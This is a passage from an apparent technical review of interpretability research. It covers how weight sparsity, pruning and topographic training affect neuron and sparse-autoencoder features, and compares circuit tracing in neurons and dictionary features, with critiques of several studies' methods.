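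Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, applied topographic training to the outputs of the attention blocks in a vision transformer. For each of 20 image classes, they found the 16 units that responded most to that class. They copied these units' activity from an image of the class into the network while it processed a different image, and measured how much the class's score changed. In the ordinary network, copying these units changed the score 1.68 times as much as copying 16 random units. In the network trained with α = 1, it changed the score 2.79 times as much.

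The individual units became no more selective. Their average selectivity was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with it, on a scale where 1 means that a unit responds to a single class. So a class's most active units can gain influence over the output without each unit representing only one class. This is plausible because the penalty makes neighboring units alike, and two similar units can both respond to the same mixture of classes. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6% with the penalty.

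The evidence that these units form clusters is weak. Ranka and colleagues chose them by activity, not position, and the average distance between them on the grid was only 6.1% smaller than in the ordinary network. The main result looks highly significant across 60 combinations of class and training run, but these came from only three runs per setting. A test on the three runs' averages gave p = 0.08.

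Sparse autoencoders trained on the topographic network also had 11% fewer active entries, which could mean less superposition. But differences in accuracy accounted for 72% of the variation in the number of active entries across the nine networks. The reported average of over 1,000 active entries also conflicts with the description of the autoencoder, which allows 32 per input.

### Removing weights during training

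SoLU and the Sparse Transformer limit activity, but a neuron can still have thousands of connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the connections themselves in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers also limited activity mildly, to a quarter of the units at each point.

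A neuron with only a few connections can't read a concept spread over hundreds of coordinates, so training has to concentrate the concept in a few of them. This also applies to the residual stream. Most rotations of it would fill the sparse matrices with nonzero entries, so the limit on nonzero weights rules them out.

To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks. For each, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and other units, called a circuit, that could do the task with every other unit fixed at its average activity. The circuits of a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model with the same overall loss.

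One circuit determines whether a Python string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. An early neuron is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 units and nine connections.

A different circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Gao and colleagues confirmed this prediction in the full sparse model, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, which is not true of dense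 models.

Some units in the circuits still represent more than one concept, especially in harder tasks. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

A small, readable circuit may also misrepresent the model. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment on simple stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then searched for circuits that did an absurd task, completing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 units did this correctly more than 95% of the time, while the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 units. Some units had a different role in the circuit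 than in the full model.

Drori set deleted units to zero rather than to their average activity, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits than Gao and colleagues' method. Drori's criticism also concerns the search for circuits and does not settle whether training with sparse weights is worthwhile. The prediction about long lists was correct, which is good evidence that at least one circuit reflects what its model does.

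### Fewer weights or fewer neurons

Sparse weights and a small number of neurons are different goals. Suppose two layers of four neurons have 16 weights between them, and we want to keep only four. We could leave each neuron with a single connection, which makes each one's role easy to trace but keeps all eight neurons and the four-by-four matrix. Or we could delete two neurons from each layer, which leaves four neurons and shrinks the matrix to two by two, with all four weights in use.

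When Gao and colleagues widened their models while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed, both performance and interpretability improved. The best models had more units, each with fewer connections. But graphics processors are poorly suited to such models. On the H100, a common AI chip, the circuits for multiplying dense blocks of numbers are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the processor, but models with scattered weights can't run efficiently on them.

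It also matters whether one counts weights or units, since the circuits in Zhang's pruned vision transformers had far fewer weights but no fewer units. Gao and colleagues' sixteenfold reduction counts connections, so it may merely reflect the sparse models having fewer weights. Drori's replication makes this less likely, because Drori counted units and found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third.

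Zhang suggests that the difference comes from when the network becomes sparse. A network that is sparse during training can learn a computation that fits its few connections, while pruning removes connections from a computation learned without that limit. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would test this.

Michaud and colleagues' method deletes whole neurons and leaves small, dense matrices that run on ordinary hardware, but they didn't examine whether the remaining neurons were any easier to understand.

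## What pruning does to the dictionary features of a language model

ResNet-50 kept most of its interpretable neurons after pruning removed most of its weights. In language models, concepts are less likely to correspond to single neurons, so researchers have studied how pruning affects the entries of a learned dictionary instead. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed 20 to 60% of the weights of three small language models, Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They trained SAEs on the residual stream about halfway through each model, before and after pruning, and counted how many entries of the first dictionary reappeared in the second.

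The pruning was unstructured, and the models got no further training afterwards.

### Two ways to choose the weights

Borobia and colleagues compared two scores for the weight that connects input j to output i, removing the weights with the lowest scores:

magnitude: |Wᵢⱼ|

Wanda: |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

Here Xⱼ is the list of values that input j takes over a sample of text, and ‖Xⱼ‖ is its Euclidean norm. Suppose one weight is 0.5 and its input has ‖Xⱼ‖ = 1, while another weight is 0.2 and its input has ‖Xⱼ‖ = 30. Magnitude pruning would remove the 0.2 weight first, but Wanda would remove the 0.5 weight first because its score is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the other's is 0.2 × 30 = 6.

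The two methods also distribute the removed weights differently. Magnitude pruning used one cutoff for the whole model, so some layers could lose a much larger share of their weights than others. Wanda compares weights only within each row of a weight matrix, so every output loses the same share. Any advantage of Wanda could come from this difference as well as from how it scores weights.

### How many features matched

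To match the dictionaries, Borobia and colleagues looked for mutual nearest neighbors. An entry in the original model's dictionary counts as surviving if its most similar entry in the pruned model's dictionary is also most similar to it, and if the cosine similarity of their directions is at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees or less). These are some of the survival rates:

| Model | Weights removed | Wanda | Magnitude |
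|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 83.9% | 73.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 60% | 17.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% | 79.4% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 71.1% | 51.1% |

Rare features survived much more often than frequent ones. In Gemma 3 with 30% of the weights removed by magnitude, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. Survival fell steadily from the rarest fifth to the most frequent in 11 of 17 conditions and nearly did so in four more. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features depend on weights that many computations share, while rare ones depend on more specialized weights that pruning is less likely to remove all at once.

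### The same random start

When Borobia and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same model from different random seeds, only 1.1 to 3.9% of the entries matched. They argue that the 50 to 80% survival rates are so far above this baseline that they must reflect real effects of pruning.

But the SAEs for the original and pruned models share 67% of their entries, while two SAEs trained on identical activations share only 3%. Different activations should not produce more overlap than identical ones, so the 67% is almost certainly due to a shared random seed. The paper uses seed 0 as its reference for comparisons between conditions, so the SAEs for the original and pruned models probably began with the same random directions.

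Two SAEs that start from the same weights can have matching entries even if they learn nothing in common. Suppose training turns an entry 33 degrees away from its starting direction, so its cosine similarity with the start is 0.84. If a second run turns the same entry just as far in an unrelated direction, the cosine similarity between the two trained entries is 0.84², or about 0.7, which reaches the threshold for a match.

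SAE entries can stay that close to their starting directions for a long time. In one of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained for their sanity checks, the typical similarity to the starting directions was still around 0.8 after about 12,000 steps, a tenth of the training. Borobia and colleagues trained for 12,000 to 20,000 steps with a learning rate a quarter as large, so their entries may also have stayed close to their starting directions, though the settings differ in other ways.

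A similar problem has come up before. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) report learning from DeepMind researchers that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma models, started from the same seed. They suspect this is why another study found such good matches between the SAEs of neighboring layers.

The control needs no new training, because Borobia and colleagues trained at least three SAEs for every condition. One could match the original model's seed 0 SAE with the pruned model's seed 1 SAE and compare the result with the 1 to 4% found for two seeds on the same model.

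### How well SAEs normally agree

A match of 1 to 4% between seeds is also unusually low. Other studies used somewhat different matching rules, but all with a threshold of 0.7:

| Study | Language model | Dictionary entries | Matched between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borobia and colleagues | Gemma and Llama, 1–2B | 9,216–18,432 | 1–4% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | about 33,000 | 42% |
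| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | about 16,000 | about 75% |

The last row comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, for which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs and calculated how often each feature reappeared.

Too little training data probably explains much of the gap. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between seeds grew with training, and their Pythia SAEs saw 8 billion tokens. Borobia and colleagues used 1.5 million tokens and went over them dozens of times. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of data directly by comparing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a version trained on 500 million tokens. The share of entries that matched that version was 2.2% with 5 million tokens and 28.9% with 50 million.

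Even these figures may be too high, because some of the SAEs being compared may have started from the same weights. In two of the three example matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, both SAEs store the feature at the same position in the dictionary, which would be very unlikely by chance among thousands of entries.

Reconstruction is a poor guide to whether an SAE has had enough training data. In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, an SAE's reconstruction came close to that of the version trained on 500 million tokens well before its individual features came close to that version's features.

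A feature without a match may not have disappeared either. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they spanned much the same subspace in every run. Each SAE had apparently learned different directions within that subspace. Likewise, a feature that pruning seems to destroy could be one that the second SAE represents with different directions.

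### Do rare features really survive?

The shared random start may explain more simply why rare features appear to survive pruning. In an SAE that keeps only the 64 strongest entries, training mostly adjusts an entry's direction when that entry is active. Training adjusts a rare entry less often, so the entry stays closer to its random start in both runs, and the two copies match whether or not pruning preserved the feature.

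When SAEs start from different seeds instead of the same weights, rare features match worst rather than best, as we would expect from this explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that almost always reappeared were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for those that almost never did. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, the rarest features were also the least likely to reappear, though the pattern was less regular among the others.

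Some of the pruned models were also so badly damaged that high survival is hard to believe. Here is the perplexity of Gemma 3 1B:

| Weights removed | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 | 64 |
| 20% | 94 | 286 |
| 30% | 333 | 822 |
| 40% | 4,472 | 9,315 |
| 50% | over 1 million | 34,020 |
| 60% | over 1 million | 110,751 |

Removing half of Gemma 3's weights by magnitude raised its perplexity above 262,000, the score of a model that gives equal probability to each of its roughly 262,000 tokens, yet 22.5% of its rarest features had a match. In Llama, the same pruning raised perplexity from 17.7 to 2,583, but 77.2% of the rarest features had a match, compared with only 1.5% of the most frequent. Damage in later layers could account for part of this, since the SAEs read the stream halfway through the model. But a large shared component from the random initialization would produce the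 same pattern.

The table also contradicts the paper's statement that Wanda consistently gives better perplexity. On Gemma 3, Wanda gave worse perplexity than magnitude pruning until half of the weights were removed. With 30% removed, the Wanda-pruned model had more matching features but worse perplexity. On Gemma 2 and Llama, Wanda did better on both feature matching and perplexity.

### Do surviving features matter more?

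If pruning preserved the features a model depends on, deleting a surviving feature should change the model's predictions more than deleting a lost one. Borobia and colleagues tested this with the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched features. They replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, set one feature to zero, and measured how much the prediction changed. In the unpruned Gemma 3, the average KL divergence was 0.695 for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst-matched ones. The two groups differed by 1.2% or less in every model.

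They conclude that survival has nothing to do with a feature's importance, but their measurement could hardly have detected a link. It compares the edited model with the original, so it includes all the damage from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. The SAE for Gemma 3 left 37% of the variance unexplained. If the reconstruction alone changes the prediction by 0.69, and deleting a typical feature adds 0.001 or 0.01, both groups will look the same. Comparing the edited model with the reconstruction before the deletion, or adding only the edit's effect to the original activations, would remove the reconstruction error from the measurement.

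Gerasimov and colleagues found that deleting features that reappear across seeds harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than deleting features that don't. This held even when they deleted four times as many of the unstable features, to compensate for those being active less often. Their experiment didn't involve pruning, but it suggests that a better test might find a link between importance and survival.

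### Using an old SAE on a pruned model

Training a new SAE takes a lot of compute, so a researcher might prefer to keep the original model's SAE. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, tried this after removing half of the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B with Wanda. They compared the original SAE with one retrained on the pruned model and with pruned copies of the original SAE.

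The table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B. It includes explained variance and RAVEL, a test of whether editing SAE entries can change one fact, such as a city's country, without changing others, such as its language. The RAVEL figures are averages over six kinds of facts.

| SAE | Stream: variance explained | Stream: RAVEL | MLP: variance explained | MLP: RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.867 | 0.70 | 0.631 | 0.61 |
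| Original, 25% pruned | 0.867 | 0.70 | 0.633 | 0.57 |
| Original, 50% pruned | 0.828 | 0.68 | 0.539 | 0.49 |
| Retrained | 0.883 | 0.67 | 0.750 | 0.36 |

The retrained SAE reconstructed the activations better, but the original was better for editing, and much better on the MLP's output. This difference may reflect how well each SAE was trained more than it reflects the pruned model. Pruning the SAE brought little benefit, since the unpruned original did about as well or better on nearly every measure. Gupte and colleagues tested every SAE only on the pruned model, so these scores don't show how much less useful the original SAE had become.

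A follow-up supplies that comparison. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, kept existing SAEs fixed and tested them on four language models before and after pruning. Keeping the SAEs fixed also avoids the problem of random seeds. Two of their tests measure whether deleting SAE entries has the intended effect:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) uses a classifier that has learned a misleading cue, such as a person's gender when the task is to identify their profession. The score measures how much the classifier improves after one deletes the entries for the cue.
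- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the entries for one class and measures whether this harms the detection of that class more than the others.

With half of the weights removed from Gemma 2 2B, the averages over all 26 layers were:

| Pruning method | Variance explained | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.284 | 0.045 |
| Magnitude | 0.793 | 0.182 | 0.013 |
| Wanda | 0.863 | 0.250 | 0.033 |
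| SparseGPT | 0.847 | 0.230 | 0.033 |

Magnitude pruning reduced the SAE's explained variance by only a tenth but its TPP score by about 70%, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that edits still work. The same caution applies to a test by Borobia and colleagues. After Wanda had removed half of Gemma 3's weights, an existing SAE left only 2.4% of the variance unexplained. They recommend keeping the old SAE in such cases, but the pruned model's perplexity was 34,020.

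### Why the choice of pruning method matters

Gupte and colleagues trace the differences between pruning methods to how much each one changes a layer's output. If pruning changes a layer's weights by ΔW, its output for input x changes by ΔWx. The average squared size of this change is

ε² = tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ)

where C is the average of xxᵀ, the same matrix that SliceGPT uses to choose directions, and tr is the sum of the diagonal. Magnitude pruning treats C as if it were the identity matrix. Wanda uses only C's diagonal, which records how active each input is but not which inputs vary together. SparseGPT, a slower method that also adjusts the weights it keeps, uses all of C.

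The entries off the diagonal matter when inputs are correlated. Suppose two inputs are nearly always equal, with

C = [[5.05, 4.95], [4.95, 5.05]]

and one output reads them with weights 1 and −1. The two contributions almost cancel, so removing both weights changes the output by only 5.05 + 5.05 − 2 × 4.95 = 0.2 on average (squared). Wanda considers each weight separately and in effect counts 5.05 for each, or 10.1 in total. It measures activity along the neurons' axes, so it can't detect that the output depends on a direction with little energy.

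Gupte and colleagues prove that the SAE's error on the pruned model can't exceed a limit that grows with ε². The proof assumes that the SAE's output never jumps when its input changes slightly. This assumption is false for the Gemma Scope SAEs in their main experiments, whose entries switch on abruptly once they pass a threshold.

The theory correctly predicts that magnitude pruning does the most damage, but it also implies that SparseGPT should do the least. On Gemma 2 2B, Wanda preserved the SAE slightly better than SparseGPT on all but one measure, even though SparseGPT gave the better language model, with a perplexity of 141 against Wanda's 212. On Gemma 3 too, the method that kept the features closest to the original did not give the best predictions.

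Gupte and colleagues also report that pruning degrades the SAEs of the middle layers most. The difference is clearest for the SCR score, which magnitude pruning lowered by 57% in the middle layers, 34% in the early layers and 18% in the late layers. But magnitude pruning lowered explained variance and TPP slightly more in the late layers. The researchers suspect that changes accumulated in earlier layers degrade the middle ones, because pruning's direct effect, ε², was smallest in the middle.

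They therefore removed fewer weights from the early layers and more from the rest, keeping the average at 50%. Perplexity fell from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT. They didn't test whether the SAEs also worked better.

### From weights to neurons

All these results on language models are for unstructured pruning, which *NIRVANA* (2025) describes as inefficient on current hardware. Structured pruning could affect dictionary features quite differently.

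The pruning method also affects whether an old SAE can still run. Deleting MLP neurons leaves the residual stream at its original width, so an SAE trained on the stream still fits. SliceGPT rotates the stream and deletes some of its coordinates, which makes it narrower. An SAE trained on 4,096 coordinates doesn't fit a stream of 3,072 until someone rotates its vectors in the same way and drops the same coordinates, and any feature that lay mostly along the deleted directions is lost.

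A more ambitious idea is to use the SAE to decide which neurons to delete. One obstacle is that a dictionary entry usually involves many neurons. For an SAE on MLP activations, a natural score for neuron j would add up its share of every entry:

sⱼ = (average of f₁²) · d₁ⱼ² + (average of f₂²) · d₂ⱼ² + …

where fᵢ is the strength of entry i and dᵢⱼ is the weight of its direction on neuron j. But if entries rarely overlap on the same neuron at the same time, and the SAE reconstructs well, this sum is roughly the neuron's average squared activity, which one can measure without an SAE. The dictionary adds something new only if one gives some entries more weight than others, for example to keep a model's knowledge of Python and drop the rest.

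Lee and Har (2026), in *Steering Sparse Autoencoder Latents to Control Dynamic Head Pruning in Vision Transformers*, amplify latents in a sparse autoencoder to change which attention heads a vision transformer skips for each image. For images of bowls, accuracy rose from 76% to 82% while the share of heads in use fell from 72% to 33%. Bowls are one favorable class, though, and skipping heads for some images doesn't make the stored model smaller. The result also doesn't show whether this method works better than ordinary scores for choosing heads.

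So far, no good evidence shows that choosing which neurons to remove from a language model works better with SAE features than with ordinary scores. Knowing what neurons respond to can help even without a dictionary. *Improving Generalization in LLM Structured Pruning via Function-Aware Neuron Grouping* (Yu, An and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons by function and judges each group mainly on the tokens most relevant to it. At 30% and 40% pruning, average accuracy was 1.5 to 8.5% higher than with FLAP and OBC, two standard structured pruning methods.

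## Tracing language-model circuits in neurons and in dictionary features

Circuit tracing identifies the parts of a model used for a particular task, rather than the parts that pruning can remove. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of SAE entries. Many researchers trace circuits in dictionary features instead, because they expect circuits of neurons to be too large to study.

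### Scoring a circuit

A circuit is a small set of nodes and connections that accounts for one behavior. A node is a single unit, such as a neuron or an SAE entry, at one position in the text, so the same neuron at two positions counts as two nodes.

Like Gao and colleagues, Arora and colleagues test a circuit with mean ablation, which fixes every node outside the circuit at its average activity. Setting those nodes to zero would be simpler, but it can give later layers inputs they rarely receive, such as a zero from a neuron whose activity is usually near 3.

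The tasks come from an existing benchmark on subject-verb agreement:

| Task | Example | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

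The measure m is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one, averaged over sentences. Let m(M) be its value for the whole model, m(C) its value when only the circuit is free to vary, m(rest) its value when only the circuit is ablated, and m(∅) its value when every node is ablated. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

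Suppose m is 5 for the whole model and 1 with every node ablated. If m is 4.6 for the circuit alone, the circuit's faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. If m is 1.4 for the model without the circuit, the circuit's completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because the nodes outside it contribute nothing to the task.

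Each sentence is paired with another in which the subject switches between singular and plural. For each task, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to score the nodes of Llama 3.1 8B, kept the highest-scoring nodes as the circuit, and tested it on 40 other pairs. They did this for several kinds of neuron and for SAEs from Llama Scope, a public collection whose dictionaries have eight times as many entries as the activations have dimensions.

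### Before and after the output matrix

Neurons did badly in earlier comparisons with SAE features. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) traced subject-verb agreement in Pythia 70M, a very small language model. About 100 SAE features accounted for most of the behavior, but it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half.

According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons of neurons with dictionary features were wrong to treat the coordinates of the MLP's output as its neurons, because these are coordinates of the residual stream. A single active neuron before the output matrix usually changes all 4,096 coordinates after it, so a circuit that needs one node before the matrix may need thousands after it.

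When Arora and colleagues traced circuits using the activations before the MLP's output matrix instead of the MLP outputs, the circuits were about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. The highest-scoring nodes were also spread through the depth of the model, whereas with MLP outputs they were concentrated in the last two layers. One would expect this if the nonlinearity makes the neurons' axes special.

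### Choosing the neurons with RelP

The remaining gap came from how the researchers chose the nodes. The most direct way to score a node is to replace its activity with its value on the partner sentence and rerun the model, but this is too slow for hundreds of thousands of nodes. A gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once, though it can be far off. If the output is v² and v goes from 0 to 2, the gradient at v = 2 is 4, which predicts a change of 8, while the actual change is 4.

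Integrated gradients, the standard remedy, averages the gradient over several steps between the two values. In this example the average is 2, which gives the right answer. Arora and colleagues first used this method with ten steps per score, then switched to relevance patching (RelP), which needs only one backward pass. They developed RelP at the same time as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues.

RelP computes the gradient as if most of the model were linear around the current input:

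- In normalization, it treats the length that the vector is divided by as a constant.
- In attention, it treats the share of attention that each token receives as a constant.
- In the nonlinearity SiLU(x) = x · σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1, it treats σ(x) as a constant.
- Where the MLP multiplies two values together, it halves the gradient.

This helps with normalization, for example, which gives the same output for x and 2x. Because of this, multiplying each input coordinate by its true gradient and adding up the results gives zero, so the input seems to contribute nothing even though the output depends on it. Holding the length constant removes this problem.

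The last rule prevents double counting. Suppose an MLP multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6. The gradient is 3 for the first number and 2 for the second, so multiplying each number by its gradient gives 6 twice, for a total of 12. Halving each result brings the total back to 6. The scores of a layer's inputs then add up to the score of its output. These rules affect only the choice of nodes, since Arora and colleagues test the resulting circuits on the original model.

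Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with the effects of real replacements on sentences in which one person gives something to another. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the two was 0.006 with ordinary gradients and 0.956 with RelP. The gains were smaller for attention. RelP isn't always better. Arora and colleagues report the same average error, 0.08, for RelP and for a method based on ordinary gradients on a benchmark that scores whole attention heads and MLPs in Llama 3.1.

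For agreement, though, RelP greatly improved the neuron circuits. With about 200 nodes, they reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, closing the gap with circuits from SAEs trained on MLP outputs. RelP improved those SAE circuits only slightly and did not improve the ones in the residual stream. So which unit gives the smallest circuit depends partly on the scoring method.

The pattern also held when the researchers scored nodes against a baseline of zero instead of using partner sentences. This matters because most real text has no natural partner. Neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than MLP-output circuits in Gemma 2 2B, and also much smaller in Gemma 2 9B. In both models, they were close to the SAE circuits in size. Using a dictionary with 65,000 entries instead of 16,000 made little difference in the 2B model.

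Connections are harder to reduce than nodes. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to get faithfulness above 80%, which is too many for a person to read.

### From Dallas to Austin

A question such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" is a more readable example. Answering it requires an intermediate step, Texas. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had used cross-layer transcoders, dictionaries that imitate the computation of several MLPs, to find such a step in a different model. Arora and colleagues looked for the same kind of step in the neurons of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

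For the Dallas question, 257 neurons scored above the threshold. Using existing automatic descriptions of what each neuron responds to, the researchers picked 23 and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied the activity of each group by a number between −4 and 4. Five groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. The "state" group had no effect on the top answer.

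One prompt is weak evidence, because the researchers chose both the neurons and the multipliers. Their test of a single "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions in their data set is more convincing. In most cases, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state by changing the neuron's activity.

### Small circuits and single meanings

A small circuit shows that a few neurons matter for a task, but not that each of them represents one concept. One of the neurons in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'", and presumably helps with many other words. In an agreement circuit, another neuron is positive at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative for plural verb and noun forms in other languages. A neuron with several roles can look simple if the test sentences involve only one of them.

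In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested neurons on a wider range of text. They treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate units and compared these with the entries of a transcoder, a dictionary that predicts an MLP's output from its input. On an automated test of how distinct a unit's examples are, neurons did about as well as transcoder entries when the examples came from the strongest activity, but noticeably worse when the examples covered the whole range.

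Individual neurons also don't seem to represent very specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected the phrase, then checked whether the text that activated each one most contained it. It did 75.6% of the time for transcoder features and close to 0% of the time for neurons, even though the chosen neurons separated texts with and without the phrase almost perfectly. A neuron can therefore be useful for detecting a concept without being specific to it.

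Neurons and dictionary entries can overlap. Across 13 transcoders, many entries in the later layers were close copies of single neurons, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 in both the direction they read and the direction they write. In most of the models, these copies accounted for around half of all the activity in late layers. They typically fired on about a third of the text that activated the matching neuron, so an entry may pick out one of the neuron's roles.

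The copies were also the most reproducible part of the dictionary. At most of the dictionary sizes tested, copies of neurons made up more than half of the entries that reappeared when training started from a different random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the other entries represent anything the model uses. But with one of their two training methods, many of these entries had stayed close to their random starting directions, so longer training might make more of them reproducible.

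### How fair the comparison with SAEs is

SAEs have known weaknesses, including feature splitting and absorption, so a comparison with one collection of them can't show how well the best possible dictionary would do. The comparison also uses neuron activations from before the MLP's output matrix, while the Llama Scope SAEs reconstruct the MLP's output.

The size of an SAE circuit also depends on how the error term is handled. This is the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Arora and colleagues included it in a circuit as a single node if its score was high enough. This can make SAE circuits look smaller than they are, because an error node contains thousands of numbers and a neuron contains only one. Leaving the errors out removes information that the model uses. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed the error nodes in Pythia's residual stream, the circuits mostly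 stopped working. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

Counting nodes can't fully resolve this. A fairer test would measure how much of a circuit's performance depends on its error nodes, or use a dictionary accurate enough that the errors don't matter.

### Consistency and specificity

Even a circuit with perfect scores may describe a task poorly. Li and Subramani (2026) add two requirements in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* A circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same units appear across examples of the task. It should also be specific, meaning that deleting it harms its own task more than deleting another task's circuit would.

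They tested five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of units with the highest scores. A task's circuit is the set of units that made this top 10% in at least half of the examples. Reuse is the average share of an example's top units that belong to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is how much accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is set to zero, minus the average loss when the other tasks' circuits are set to zero. EAP-IG is a scoring method based on integrated gradients.

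| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of large parts were consistent but hardly specific, while circuits of neurons were specific but not consistent. Mean ablation gave similar results.

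The sizes of the circuits explain some of this contrast. Gemma 2 2B has 234 attention heads and MLPs in total, so a circuit made of the top 10% has about 24 units. With EAP-IG, nearly all of these units were MLPs, and the model has only 26 MLPs. Circuits for different tasks therefore had to overlap heavily, because each contained almost every MLP.

The top 10% of neurons is more than 20,000 per example, about 100 times as many as Arora and colleagues needed for agreement. Many of these probably have scores so close to zero that their ranking is mostly noise, which would lower reuse. Reuse stayed low with the top 1%, but that is still over 2,000 neurons. The results therefore don't rule out a small, consistent core, but they do show that a circuit found by averaging over a task may not describe each example.

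The common part can be misleading. In one task, the model reads a sentence about two people and has to name the one who receives something. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting the 256 SAE entries that most examples shared left accuracy at 100%. Deleting each example's own highest-scoring entries made the correct name more than 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared entries represent the sentence template, while the entries that select the name vary from example to example.

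The scoring method also strongly affects which units end up in a circuit. For the same task, the neuron circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP had an overlap of only 0.16 (shared units divided by all units in either circuit). For circuits of heads and MLPs, the overlap was 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with SAE entries from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B:

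| | Neurons | SAE entries |
|---|---|---|
| Average reuse | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Specificity gap, as a share of original accuracy | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Average number of units in a task's circuit | 2,242 | 226 |

Most of the difference in reuse came from addition. Otherwise, dictionary features were only slightly more consistent than neurons and about as specific, which supports Arora and colleagues.

The last row seems to contradict them, because deleting the SAE circuits did about as much damage with a tenth of the units. But the method itself made the SAE circuits smaller. For SAEs, Li and Subramani took 10% of only the entries that differed between an example and its altered version, which is about 1,000 to 3,000 entries per example, compared with about 24,000 neurons. They also left the SAE's error in place, which may have hidden some of the damage. To find out which unit gives smaller circuits,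 one would have to delete equal numbers of neurons and SAE entries and compare the loss of accuracy.

### Testing neurons on ordinary text

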